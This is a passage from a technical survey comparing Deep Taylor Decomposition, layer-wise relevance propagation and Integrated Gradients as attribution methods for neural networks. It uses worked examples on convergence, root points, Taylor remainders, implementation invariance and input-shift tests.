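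Negative shares can prevent this. If each neuron instead passes 150% to the neuron below and −50% to the other, (1, 0) becomes (1.5, −0.5) and then (2.5, −1.5), so the two classes move further apart. In practice, the αβ rules of LRP no longer converged when α and β were large enough, but their maps were rather noisy.

The theorem describes infinitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured convergence in real networks. They replaced the relevance of the final layer with random vectors, passed these down through the network and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. They used 200 images for each of three networks: VGG-16, the deeper ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. Even in the small network, the median similarity for the z⁺ rule was above 0.999999.

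Most of the other methods that alter the backward pass also converged. The main exceptions were LRP-0, which amounts to gradient × input, and DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value at a reference input. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets them influence each other. Without this interaction, it converged too. Integrated Gradients avoids the convergence problem because it uses the network's actual gradients.

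DTD can't avoid convergence just by switching to another of its original rules, because it requires relevance to be non-negative, which makes the matrices converge. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) explains the insensitivity under milder assumptions. It does not require non-negative matrices, so it also covers methods such as guided backpropagation, which filters out negative gradients instead.

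Sixt and colleagues suggest several reasons why few people had noticed. Standard image collections usually show one kind of object per picture, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. Users also tend to blame the network for a strange map. In some applications, the later layers may not matter much. For instance, local details in a brain scan can be enough to indicate Alzheimer's disease, and the scan contains little conflicting evidence.

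### Composite rules restore some class sensitivity

Defenders of LRP can reply that practitioners now combine LRP-0 with the z⁺ rule on image networks, and that the resulting maps do change with the class.

Sixt and colleagues confirm that this helps on VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers. LRP-0 preserves the differences between classes in these layers, and convergence begins only in the convolutional layers below. But changing the class then does little more than brighten or darken whole areas of the map. If the last convolutional layer has an 8 by 8 grid of positions, the class determines the brightness of 64 areas, while the pattern within each stays nearly the same.

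The composite did not solve the problem on ResNet-50. That network has only one fully connected layer, and the averaging step before it weights every position equally. The last convolutional layers work on a 7 by 7 grid, where a few overlapping 3 by 3 filters mix information from most of the image.

Contrastive LRP subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class. This removes what the maps have in common, but both still come from the same converging product. A composite can therefore show roughly where the evidence for a class lies and still be unreliable about which details within that area matter.

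### CLEVR-XAI and its re-run

The strongest experimental support for the z⁺ rule comes from a benchmark in which the relevant objects are known. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) compared ten explanation methods on a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. For a question about one object's shape, a good map should highlight that object.

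The z⁺ rule did this particularly well. In the published 2022 version of their study, Arras and colleagues suggested that rank-one convergence might matter mainly in very deep networks.

Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network as in the original study, and it answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, compared with 93.3% in the original. They then compared 1,000 maps for the correct answer with maps for a wrong answer of the same type, such as "sphere" instead of "cube", and with maps for a different question about the same scene. The highlighted area moved when they changed the question, but changing only the answer made no visible difference to the maps.

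The network's design explains both results. It combines every pair of positions in its 8 by 8 image grid (4,096 pairs) with an encoding of the question. The image and question parts learn to work together during training, so positions that match the question produce stronger activations. The z⁺ rule follows these activations to the right object, even though it has lost the information about the answer.

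The benchmark and the re-run are therefore compatible. The maps for "cube" and "sphere" can also reasonably highlight the same object, because the network has to use that object to decide between the two answers. But the maps can't show which features support one answer over the other. Sixt and Landgraf point out that someone could retrain the final layers to answer "sphere" wherever they used to answer "cube", and the map would not reveal the change.

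### Judging the rules by their performance

One can also defend LRP rules by how well they perform in tests, whatever their derivation. Methods that barely respond to changes in a network's weights can still rank pixels well in deletion tests. AttnLRP also did well in such tests on transformers, although it does not require its reference points to be roots.

Under this defence, Taylor's theorem is no longer a reason to trust the rules, so they need evidence for each kind of network and each use. The developers' 2019 overview of LRP already treats the choice of rules as partly practical. It advises users to inspect the network's layers and consider what kind of explanation people find easiest to understand. That may make a map easier to read, but the map can still misrepresent the network.

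Besides comparing classes, Sixt and colleagues supported their criticism by replacing the network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and checking whether the maps changed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) questions this kind of test. A map of pure noise, drawn afresh each time, would change completely and pass, although it explains nothing. We should also expect some similarity between the maps, because the lower layers keep their weights and still respond to the same edges and shapes. The test is therefore better at exposing insensitive methods than at ranking the rest. The theorem and the comparison of classes also support rank-one convergence, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on this test.

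### PatternAttribution: learning the root from data

Training data might determine the root points if the theory doesn't. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) had already observed in *Learning how to explain neural networks* that DTD allows infinitely many rules. Their method, PatternAttribution, splits a neuron's input into a signal, which varies with the output, and a distractor, which contains no information about the output. It uses the distractor as the root point.

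They explain the idea with a linear model. Two features are generated as

x = y·(1, 0) + ε·(1, 1)

where y is the quantity to predict and ε is noise that affects both features equally. The weights (1, −1) recover y exactly, because subtracting the second feature from the first cancels the noise. The second feature contains nothing but noise, yet its weight is as large as the first one's.

With y = 1 and ε = 2, the input is (3, 2) and the output is 1. The rules give the following results.

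| Rule | Root point | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| z | (0, 0) | (3, −2) |
| w² | (2.5, 2.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| PatternAttribution | (2, 2) | (1, 0) |

The z rule includes the noise in its attribution, and the w² rule gives half the credit to a feature with no information about y. PatternAttribution removes the distractor, (2, 2), and gives all the credit to the first feature. The z⁺ rule also gives (1, 0), but only because the signal lies entirely in the feature with the positive weight.

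For real data, the distractor is unknown and has to be estimated. For a linear neuron with output y = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, the method computes a pattern a from the training data:

aᵢ = cov(xᵢ, y) / var(y)

This measures how much feature i tends to rise when the output rises by 1. The estimated signal is aᵢy, the root point is xᵢ − aᵢy, and the attribution is

Rᵢ = wᵢaᵢy

In the example, the pattern is (1, 0). The products wᵢaᵢ always add up to 1, so the relevance adds up to the output. In a deep network, the method learns a pattern for each neuron. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) describes the next step as searching for the neuron's root in the direction of its pattern.

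The formula is based on the criterion that what remains after removing the signal should be uncorrelated with the output. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that several estimators can satisfy this criterion and propose two. In VGG-16, the learned directions captured more information about the neurons' outputs than the weight vectors did, which suggests that distractors also matter in deep networks.

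PatternAttribution's choice of root has a rationale, but the resulting attribution shows where the signal lies in the data, not which inputs the model uses. The second feature in the example gets no credit, although changing it would change the model's output. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), which studies features of this kind, calls the choice of root critically important when applying DTD.

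The other objections still apply to PatternAttribution. Its learned roots may lie outside the input's linear region. Sixt and colleagues found that it also converges, though more slowly than the z⁺ rule. When they randomized the last layer of VGG-16, the map changed sign but kept its structure. They could not prove that the method must converge, and they tested only one set of learned patterns.

### Later attempts to choose better roots

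Work on DTD has continued despite the criticism. *Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024) accepts that roots can leave the linear region and that this harms the explanations. It uses gradient descent to learn how to find roots, constrains the final choice, and reports significantly better results on a range of classifiers. Better roots could meet the linear-region objection, but the under-determination remains because the constraints and the learning objective now decide which explanation the user gets, and these need their own justification. Sixt (2024) restated the original conclusion in a doctoral thesis.

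*Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) treats the freedom as part of the method. It starts from the Taylor expansion at any reference point and rewrites it as

f(x) = Σᵢ Jᵢxᵢ + b

where Jᵢ is the slope at the reference point. The bias b collects everything else, including the output at the reference point and the approximation error. The user then has two choices to make: where to measure the slopes, and how to divide b among the inputs. The equation holds for any reference point, even one in the wrong linear region, because b absorbs whatever the slopes miss.

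## The mathematical relation between the two methods

A first-order Taylor attribution leaves a remainder that it does not assign to any feature. Integrated Gradients (IG), starting from the same reference point, divides that remainder among the features by a fixed rule, so we can write the difference between the two methods exactly. Deep Taylor Decomposition (DTD) differs more from IG because it uses a separate reference point for each neuron.

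### Taylor's theorem with its exact remainder

Taylor's theorem approximates a function by a polynomial and gives an exact formula for what the polynomial misses. At order zero, the polynomial is just the constant f(x'). With d = x − x', the theorem then reads

f(x) = f(x') + ∫₀¹ Σᵢ dᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x' + αd) dα

Integrated Gradients is a zeroth-order Taylor expansion around the baseline, with the whole remainder split by feature. The remainder is an integral that can be written as a sum over features, and its i-th term is the IG attribution of feature i.

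At order one, the theorem adds the slopes at the reference point and has a different remainder:

f(x) = f(x') + Σᵢ dᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x') + ∫₀¹ (1 − α) Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢ Hᵢⱼ(x' + αd) dⱼ dα

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry Hᵢⱼ measures how fast the slope for feature i changes as feature j changes. The first-order Taylor attribution, Tᵢ = dᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x'), keeps the middle sum and drops the integral.

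To compare the two feature by feature, follow the slope for feature i along the line. It starts at its value at x' and changes at the rate Σⱼ Hᵢⱼdⱼ. A change at position α affects the rest of the line, which is a fraction 1 − α of its length, so it enters the average slope with the weight 1 − α. Multiplying by the distance dᵢ gives

IGᵢ − Tᵢ = dᵢ ∫₀¹ (1 − α) Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ(x' + αd) dⱼ dα

The sum of these gaps over all features equals the first-order remainder, which Montavon and colleagues leave out. IG includes this remainder and splits the term for each mixed derivative Hᵢⱼ equally between features i and j.

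Similarly, if we multiply dᵢ by the slope at the input, the result exceeds IG by the same integral with weight α in place of 1 − α. Each method's difference from IG therefore gives the most weight to curvature near the point where that method takes the slope, which is the reference point for the Taylor attribution and the input for gradient × input.

For f = x₁²x₂ at (2, 3), with (0, 0) as the reference point, the second derivatives on the line are H₁₁ = 6α, H₁₂ = 4α and H₂₂ = 0. The slope for x₁ changes at a rate of 6α · 2 + 4α · 3 = 24α, and the slope for x₂ at a rate of 4α · 2 = 8α. The integral of (1 − α)α from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so the gaps are 2 · 24/6 = 8 for x₁ and 3 · 8/6 = 4 for x₂.

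| Attribution | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Taylor at the root (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Gradient × input | 24 | 12 | 36 |

Both slopes rise all the way along the line, so each is too low at the start and too high at the end.

In a ReLU network, the second derivatives are zero inside each linear region and the slope jumps at the kinks, so the integral becomes a sum. A kink at position α contributes dᵢ(1 − α) times the jump in slope. On the line from 0 to 2, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has one kink, at α = 1/2, where the slope falls by 1. The gap is therefore 2 · 1/2 · (−1) = −1, which equals the IG attribution of 1 minus the Taylor attribution of 2. If the line crosses no kink, the gap is zero. IG and Taylor therefore normally agree when the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, which Sixt and Landgraf require for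 a valid expansion.

### How Integrated Gradients divides each Taylor term

The gap formula combines all the terms beyond first order in one integral. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2020) shows how IG divides each of these terms among the features. Every term in a Taylor expansion is a constant times a product of powers, such as d₁²d₂. If feature i has the power kᵢ and the powers add up to K, IG assigns kᵢ/K of the term to feature i.

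At position α on the line, each distance dⱼ has grown to αdⱼ, so the term is αᴷ times its final value. Its slope with respect to feature i, multiplied by dᵢ, is kᵢαᴷ⁻¹ times the final value. The integral of αᴷ⁻¹ from 0 to 1 is 1/K, so feature i receives a fraction kᵢ/K of the term's final value.

For x₁²x₂, IG assigns 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂, or 8 and 4 of the 12 units. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn used this division as one of the conditions that uniquely determine IG.

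A term with only one feature in it goes entirely to that feature, so the rule matters only for interactions. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, give the example of a model that recognises a study room from three objects, each coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent:

f = 3 · book + 2 · desk · lamp · book

With all three present, the output is 5. Starting from an empty room, the methods give the following results.

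| Method | Book | Desk | Lamp | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Taylor at the empty room | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 5 |
| Removing one object at a time | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

The Taylor attribution omits the interaction, and removing the objects one by one counts it three times. IG counts it once and divides it equally among the objects, because each object's variable appears in the interaction term with exponent 1.

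When the variables in a term have unequal powers, IG's attributions differ from Shapley values, which divide the term equally. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) compare the two methods in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, using x₁x₂² + x₁³x₂ + x₁²x₂x₃² at (10, 2, 1). IG gives x₁ about 1,593 and x₂ about 567, while Shapley values give each about 1,087. They consider both divisions reasonable, with IG suited to sharing returns among investors, since those who put in more should get more back. Shapley values suit neighbouring pixels, because a bright pixel is not necessarily more informative about an object than the darker one beside it.

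The expansion can also start at the input, as in the 2020 and 2021 papers. Let Δ be the step from the input back to the baseline, which is (−2, −3) in the running example. The expansion then has five terms besides the constant 12.

| Term | Value | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12Δ₁ | −24 | −24 | 0 |
| 4Δ₂ | −12 | 0 | −12 |
| 3Δ₁² | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 4Δ₁Δ₂ | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Δ₁²Δ₂ | −12 | −8 | −4 |
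| Sum | −12 | −8 | −4 |

The sums are negative because the step goes from the input to the baseline. Reversing their signs gives 8 and 4 again. The first two rows alone, also with reversed signs, are gradient × input. Gradient × input therefore keeps only the first-order terms of IG's expansion around the input, just as the Taylor attribution at the baseline keeps only those of the expansion around the baseline.

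### Why the rule needs a smooth function

The kᵢ/K rule requires the function to equal its Taylor series along the whole line, which is always true of polynomials but usually not of ReLU networks. Inside a linear region of a ReLU network, every derivative above the first is zero, so the series extends that region's slope past the kinks where the network's slope changes.

Deng and her co-authors therefore apply the rule to softplus networks as stand-ins for ReLU networks. The convergence result of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn for smoothed networks supports this step. But softplus only partly removes the difficulty, because its Taylor series at z = 0 converges only for z between −π and π, and sharper versions that resemble a ReLU more closely have an even shorter range. The IG integral still exists, but over a long path we may not be able to split it into Taylor terms.

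Even when the series converges, its first few terms may not approximate IG well. Deng and colleagues compared IG with its terms up to second order on small networks that recognize handwritten digits. The squared difference was 3.5% of the squared size of the attributions for a fully connected network, but 40% for a convolutional one. They blame the larger difference on the second-order approximation of the convolutional network, which had an average error of 42%.

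### Agreement on a single neuron

A ReLU neuron is linear on each side of the plane that contains its root points. A straight line from a root x' to an input x that activates the neuron stays on the active side, where the slope for feature i is the weight wᵢ. With x' as the baseline, IG therefore gives feature i an attribution of wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ'), which equals its DTD relevance.

A neuron with weights (2, −1) and a bias of −1 outputs 4 for the input (3, 1). With the root of the w² rule, (1.4, 1.8), as the baseline, IG gives (3.2, 0.8). With the root of the z⁺ rule, (1, 1), it gives (4, 0). Both match the DTD results. With (0, 0) as the baseline, IG gives (4.8, −0.8), because the neuron is inactive for the first fifth of the line from the baseline to the input.

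The baseline need not be the root itself. Deng and colleagues derive a formula for a single neuron with any activation function:

IGᵢ = (wᵢdᵢ / Σₖ wₖdₖ) · (f(x) − f(x'))

Moving the baseline x' along the line past the root does not change the result, because all the distances grow by the same factor, which cancels, and f(x') is still zero. Each DTD rule therefore also corresponds to IG from a simple baseline.

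| Baseline | How it differs from the input | Attribution | DTD rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 1.8) | Nearest root | (3.2, 0.8) | w² |
| (0, 1) | Input with the positive weight set to zero | (4, 0) | z⁺ |
| (0, 3) | Each input at its least favourable value between 0 and 3 | (3, 1) | zᴮ |
| (0, 0) | Both inputs set to zero | (4.8, −0.8) | z |

For one neuron, IG and DTD are the same method with different reference points. Deng and colleagues call DTD improper for attribution because the z⁺ rule assigns the effects of inhibiting inputs to the exciting ones. This is true relative to (0, 0), where the rule adds the second feature's −0.8 to the first feature's 4.8 and gives the first feature 4. Relative to (0, 1), however, the second feature has not changed and should get nothing. The criticism depends on the assumption that every feature starts from the baseline IG uses, which a defender of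 DTD can reject for a single neuron.

### Agreement in networks without biases

The second case of agreement covers whole networks. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, consider ReLU networks in which every bias is zero. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number α multiplies the output by the same number:

f(αx) = α · f(x)

If we differentiate both sides with respect to xᵢ, the factor α cancels, so the gradient at αx equals the gradient at x. The points αx form the straight line from the zero baseline to the input. The slope is therefore constant along that line, and its average equals the slope at the input:

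IGᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x)

This is gradient × input. Ancona and colleagues had already proved that LRP-0 gives the same result in ReLU networks, so all three methods coincide.

Hesse and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if scaling the input by α scales the output by αᵏ, IG equals gradient × input divided by k. The function x₁²x₂ has k = 3, so where its gradient × input is (24, 12), its IG is (8, 4).

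The result applies to the raw class score of networks built from convolutions, ReLUs, skip connections, and average or maximum pooling. It doesn't apply to probabilities or to transformers with softmax attention, because softmax does not scale in this way.

Removing the biases could make a network much less accurate. The researchers trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases. They measured how often the correct label was among the network's top five guesses, and the average difference between gradient × input and IG, relative to the size of the attributions.

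| Network | Top-five accuracy, with / without biases | Difference from IG, with / without biases |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% / 78.54% | 79.0% / 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% / 90.25% | 97.8% / 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% / 91.12% | 93.8% / 0.0% |

Removing the biases lowered accuracy by at most 1.44 percentage points. Gradient × input was a very poor substitute for IG in networks with biases, but the two methods nearly coincided once the biases were removed. The small remaining differences come from approximating the integral numerically.

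Scaling also explains why these networks avoid saturation along the path from a black image, if black is represented by zero. At a fifth of full brightness, each class score is a fifth of its full value, so the order of the classes stays the same. Reducing the contrast of the photographs therefore did not change the accuracy of the bias-free AlexNet, but it sharply lowered that of the ordinary AlexNet.

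The shortcut is faster because one gradient replaces the roughly 128 that the researchers needed for IG to converge. This matters most when the attributions are part of training, for example to discourage a network from relying on certain features. Hesse and colleagues estimate that training a ResNet-50 this way would take about 130 times as long with Expected Gradients and 32 reference samples. However, the shortcut works only with a baseline of zero. A bias-free network also always outputs zero for an input of zeros, which may be wrong for the task.

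Agreement among three methods is also no evidence that their shared result is a good explanation. In these networks, IG has exactly the same noise as the gradient at the input.

### Divergence with two neurons

The z⁺ and w² rules do not join this agreement, even in a network with no biases and only two hidden neurons:

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At the input (2, 1), the neurons output 3 and 1, so the total is 4. IG with a zero baseline gives (2, 1) for the first neuron and (2, −1) for the second. By linearity, the network's attributions are the sum, (4, 0). The attribution to x₂ is zero because x₂ adds 1 to the first neuron's output and subtracts 1 from the second's.

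DTD first gives each hidden neuron a relevance equal to its output and then expands each neuron at its own root.

| Neuron | w² root | w² relevance | z⁺ root | z⁺ relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | (0.5, −0.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Network | | (2, 2) | | (3, 1) |

Every expansion in the table is exact, and all three attributions add up to 4. IG would reproduce every row if we applied it to each neuron separately, using that neuron's root as the baseline. The attributions differ only when we add up relevances that refer to different roots.

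A single Taylor expansion of the whole network gives the same attributions as IG in this example. The root nearest to (2, 1) is (0, 0), and the slopes on the input's side of the root are (2, 0), so the attributions are (4, 0). The results therefore differ according to whether the network has one reference point or several. Using one gradient instead of an average of gradients makes no difference here.

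Changing the baseline cannot make IG give (3, 1) or (2, 2) either. Both add up to 4, which requires the baseline to be a root of the whole network. From any such root, IG attributes at most 2 − √3, or about 0.27, to x₂.

### Which answer is right?

The attribution (4, 0) agrees better with what happens when we change the input. With x₁ at 2, the output stays at 4 for any x₂ between −2 and 2. Someone who takes (3, 1) to mean that x₂ supplies a quarter of the output will expect the output to fall when x₂ is set to zero, but it stays at 4.

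The network does depend on x₂, although (4, 0) assigns it nothing. At (0, 1), the output is 1, and all of it comes from x₂. The Shapley–Shubik method also includes the order in which x₂ changes first, so it gives (3.5, 0.5). If x₂ always changes first, the result is (3, 1), the same as with the z⁺ rule. The z⁺ result is thus a possible division of the output between two features that start from zero, although the rule does not derive it that way.

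The w² attribution is harder to defend. The input x₂ gets credit in the first neuron because its value of 1 is higher than −0.5, and in the second because 1 is lower than 1.5. Its total of 2 combines credit for being high with credit for being low, and no single alternative input could serve as the reference for both comparisons.

If the numbers are meant to be shares of the output relative to an input of zeros, (4, 0) has the best support. The z⁺ rule instead identifies which inputs help activate the active neurons. This can help locate an object in a photograph, where the user may not care that one neuron's response to a pixel cancels another's. But the map should not then be read as showing what would happen if the pixels changed.

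### Two networks that compute the same function

Since DTD adds up results from separate neurons, its attributions can depend on how a network divides the work among them. Sundararajan and colleagues made this point in 2017 about layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT. Their example consists of two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

If x₁ is at least 1, the networks f and g both subtract 1 from it and then subtract ReLU(x₂), so they agree. If x₁ is below 1, both output zero. The networks therefore compute the same function, but f subtracts the 1 in its last layer and g subtracts it in its first. At (3, 1), both output 1.

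| Method | Network f | Network g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Gradient × input | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| z rule, with no share for biases | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| z⁺ rule | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The z rule gives different results for f and g because the inputs to the last neuron are 3 and 1 in f but 2 and 1 in g. DeepLIFT with a reference of (0, 0) gives the same two results.

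Sundararajan and colleagues trace the failure to the chain rule, by which the gradients of successive layers multiply to give the gradient of the whole network, however the layers are arranged. LRP and DeepLIFT instead use ratios of finite changes, which do not generally multiply this way. The ratios do cancel correctly in a chain of single numbers, so the failure requires a neuron with several inputs.

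Multiplying the average slopes of successive neurons can give the wrong attribution, because an average of products generally differs from a product of averages. In network g, the hidden neuron ReLU(x₁ − 1) rises by 2 between the baseline and the input while x₁ rises by 3, an average slope of 2/3. The last neuron's output and its weighted sum both rise by 1, an average slope of 1. Multiplying these two slopes by the change of 3 in x₁ gives x₁ an attribution of 2. But the hidden neuron only starts to rise a third of the way along the line, and the last neuron's output stays at zero until halfway. The true average slope of the output with respect to x₁ is therefore only 1/2, and the attribution is 1.5.

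The example does not catch the z⁺ rule, but a slightly different one does. For inputs that are zero or positive, ReLU(x₁) is the same function as

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + 9x₂) − ReLU(9x₂))

At (1, 1), the first version gives all the relevance to x₁. In the second version, the hidden neurons output 10 and 9. The z⁺ rule passes all the relevance to the first neuron, then divides it between x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 1 to 9. The result is (0.1, 0.9), although x₂ has no effect on the output.

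The same construction works in image networks. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) uses classifiers in which some regions of the image have no connection to the output being explained. Inserting a linear layer adds signals from those regions, but they cancel out one layer later, so the predictions stay the same. The z⁺ rule then moves nearly all of the attribution to the disconnected regions.

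### Is internal structure evidence?

The argument for implementation invariance is that a network's structure can be accidental. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a network with more parameters than it needs can represent the same function in several ways, and its random starting weights may determine which one training finds. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) adds that without this axiom, attributions may reflect unimportant details of the model's structure instead of its actual decisions.

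Defenders of propagation methods reply that these methods are meant to use the network's structure. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes including a model's internal organisation in the explanation as a strength, and credits it for good results with little computation. Montavon and colleagues likewise argue that training divides a hard problem into simpler parts, which are easier to explain one at a time. Two networks with the same outputs may work differently, and a researcher who studies their internal mechanisms would want to know that.

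That reply justifies using structure to study mechanisms, but not attributing 90% of the output to a feature that has no effect on it. Some structural differences are also plainly irrelevant. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) accepts that propagation methods depend on structure by design, but still lists this among their problems. Its example is a convolution followed by batch normalization, a rescaling step. Both operations are linear when the network makes a prediction, so they can be merged into one layer without changing the output, but the relevances can change. Merging such layers before computing relevances, which is part of canonization, removes this source of variation but can't put every pair of equivalent networks into the same form.

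IG has a related weakness, as the two smoking models showed. Implementation invariance guarantees that two networks get the same attributions only if they agree on every input, including inputs that never occur. Two networks that make the same predictions on real data can still get different attributions, from IG because the functions may differ between real cases, and from DTD because the networks may be wired differently.

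### The methods side by side

The table compares IG with a Taylor expansion of the whole network at its nearest root and with DTD under the w², z⁺ and zᴮ rules. LRP-0 differs from DTD in two rows. It allows negative relevance, and it is guaranteed to conserve relevance only in a network without biases, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* notes for LRP.

| | Integrated Gradients | Taylor at the nearest root | Deep Taylor Decomposition |
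|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | One baseline, chosen by the user | One root, found by a search | One root per neuron, set by the rule |
| Completeness | Yes, up to numerical error | Only if the remainder is zero | Yes, by construction |
| Sign | Positive or negative | Not negative for smooth functions | Never negative |
| Implementation invariance | Yes | Yes, if the search depends only on the function | No |
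| Access needed | Outputs and input gradients | Outputs and input gradients | Weights and activations of every layer |
| Cost | Often 20 to 300 gradients, sometimes far more | A search with many gradients | One forward and one backward pass |

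## Experiments that compare the two methods

A 2017 experiment tested how shifting the data, but not the reference point, affects the attributions of Integrated Gradients (IG) and Deep Taylor Decomposition (DTD). Later comparisons mostly omit the original DTD. Comparisons on transformers instead test IG against newer rules of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

### The constant-shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons to classify handwritten MNIST digits. The pixels ran from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the network reached an accuracy of 98.3%. The researchers then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0, and built a second network for the shifted digits without any further training. They kept all the weights and changed only the biases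 in the first layer. If m is the shift, a neuron with weights w and bias b gets the new bias b − w·m, which leaves its weighted sum as it was:

w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

Every later activation is therefore the same in both networks, and so are the outputs and the gradients. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the explanations should be the same too, a requirement they call input invariance. Besides the shift of −1, they tried adding a checkerboard pattern or a faint drawing of a cat to every digit. The table shows whether the heatmaps of the two networks matched.

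| Method | Shift of −1 | Checkerboard or cat |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | No | No |
| IG, zero baseline | No | No |
| IG, black baseline | Yes | No |
| DTD, zero root | No | No |
| DTD, learned root (PatternAttribution) | Yes | Yes |

The black baseline sets every pixel to the smallest value in the data, so it moves from 0 to −1 when the digits are shifted down by 1. A uniform baseline can't match the checkerboard shift, which changes only some pixels, and the checkerboard appeared in the heatmaps. PatternAttribution computes its root from covariances in the training data, which don't change when a constant is added to the inputs.

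To make a cat appear as the explanation of a digit, the researchers chose the heatmap s that they wanted gradient × input to show for one digit x, and solved for the shift at each pixel, m = s / (gradient) − x. They limited the shift to ±0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared with gradient × input, both IG baselines and the zero root. SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions over noisy copies of the input, did not make a sensitive method pass the test with the shift of −1.

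### A fault of the methods or of the baseline?

A single neuron is enough to reproduce the failure. With weights (2, −1) and a bias of −1, it outputs 4 for the input (3, 1). If we subtract 1 from both features, the input becomes (2, 0), and changing the bias to 0 keeps the output at 4.

| Neuron | Input | Baseline | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | (4.8, −0.8) |
| Shifted | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (4, 0) |
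| Shifted | (2, 0) | (−1, −1) | (4.8, −0.8) |

In the shifted neuron, (0, 0) corresponds to (1, 1) in the original, so with (0, 0) as the baseline, IG correctly computes attributions from a different starting point. Moving the baseline by the same amount as the data restores the original attribution for any shift, including the checkerboard and the cat, because the distances xᵢ − xᵢ' stay the same and every point on the path has the same gradient as its counterpart in the first network. I would attribute the problem to the unshifted baseline rather than to the integral.

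The heatmap with the checkerboard is accurate for the second network. That network's biases are set to cancel a pattern that every image contains, so a plain image without the pattern changes the output. But comparing the input with that plain image is useless, because the network never receives such an image. A baseline drawn from the data avoids this problem. For example, Expected Gradients over the training images would pass all these tests, since its baselines carry the same shift as the input.

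Kindermans and colleagues warn that users can easily misrepresent a model accidentally when they don't understand what their reference point implies. A cat in the explanation of a digit is easy to notice, but a similar error in an audio or language model could go unseen. They suggest normalizing the data to undo the shift, but concede that this would not protect against every other transformation.

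The test also covers only part of DTD. It uses a zero root, which corresponds to the z rule, whereas Montavon and colleagues used the w² and zᴮ rules for pixels. Only the first layer's rule matters, because the shift doesn't change the hidden activations. The w² rule sets each pixel's share from the weights alone, so it would pass with any shift. The zᴮ rule would pass if the user shifted each pixel's assumed minimum and maximum along with the data.

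### What higher-order terms add

Deng and colleagues benchmarked six methods, including IG, Expected Gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient × input, but not DTD. Their results are only indirectly relevant to DTD, in that they show how much an explanation loses when it uses only the first-order terms of a Taylor expansion.

They measured this with a score called infidelity, which is how badly the attribution predicts the change in output when square patches are removed from an image of a digit. Lower is better. Adding the second-order terms reduced infidelity from 0.48 to 0.27 on a convolutional network with sigmoid activations, but only from 0.84 to 0.75 on one with softplus activations. These scores are for truncated expansions around the input, not for IG, which assigns terms of every order, or DTD, which expands around root points inside the network.

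Second-order terms were also not enough to reproduce IG's attributions on the sigmoid network, where the formula had an error of 40%. The error was 33% for the corresponding DeepLIFT formula and 13% for the one for blanking out single pixels. On a model that was a second-degree polynomial, the IG formula had an error of only 0.12%, which came from approximating the integral.

Deng and colleagues also rated each method on three principles: a small Taylor error, a correct division of interactions, and an unbiased baseline. They judged that gradient × input follows none of these, DeepLIFT one, IG two and Expected Gradients all three. Methods that follow more principles tended to have lower infidelity on digits. On ImageNet photographs, they also placed more of their top-ranked pixels inside the hand-drawn box around the object, for VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet18. This is modest evidence, because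 the comparison covers only six methods and the researchers chose the principles themselves. Another advantage of Expected Gradients over gradient × input could produce the same trend.

### Evaluation tests need a baseline too

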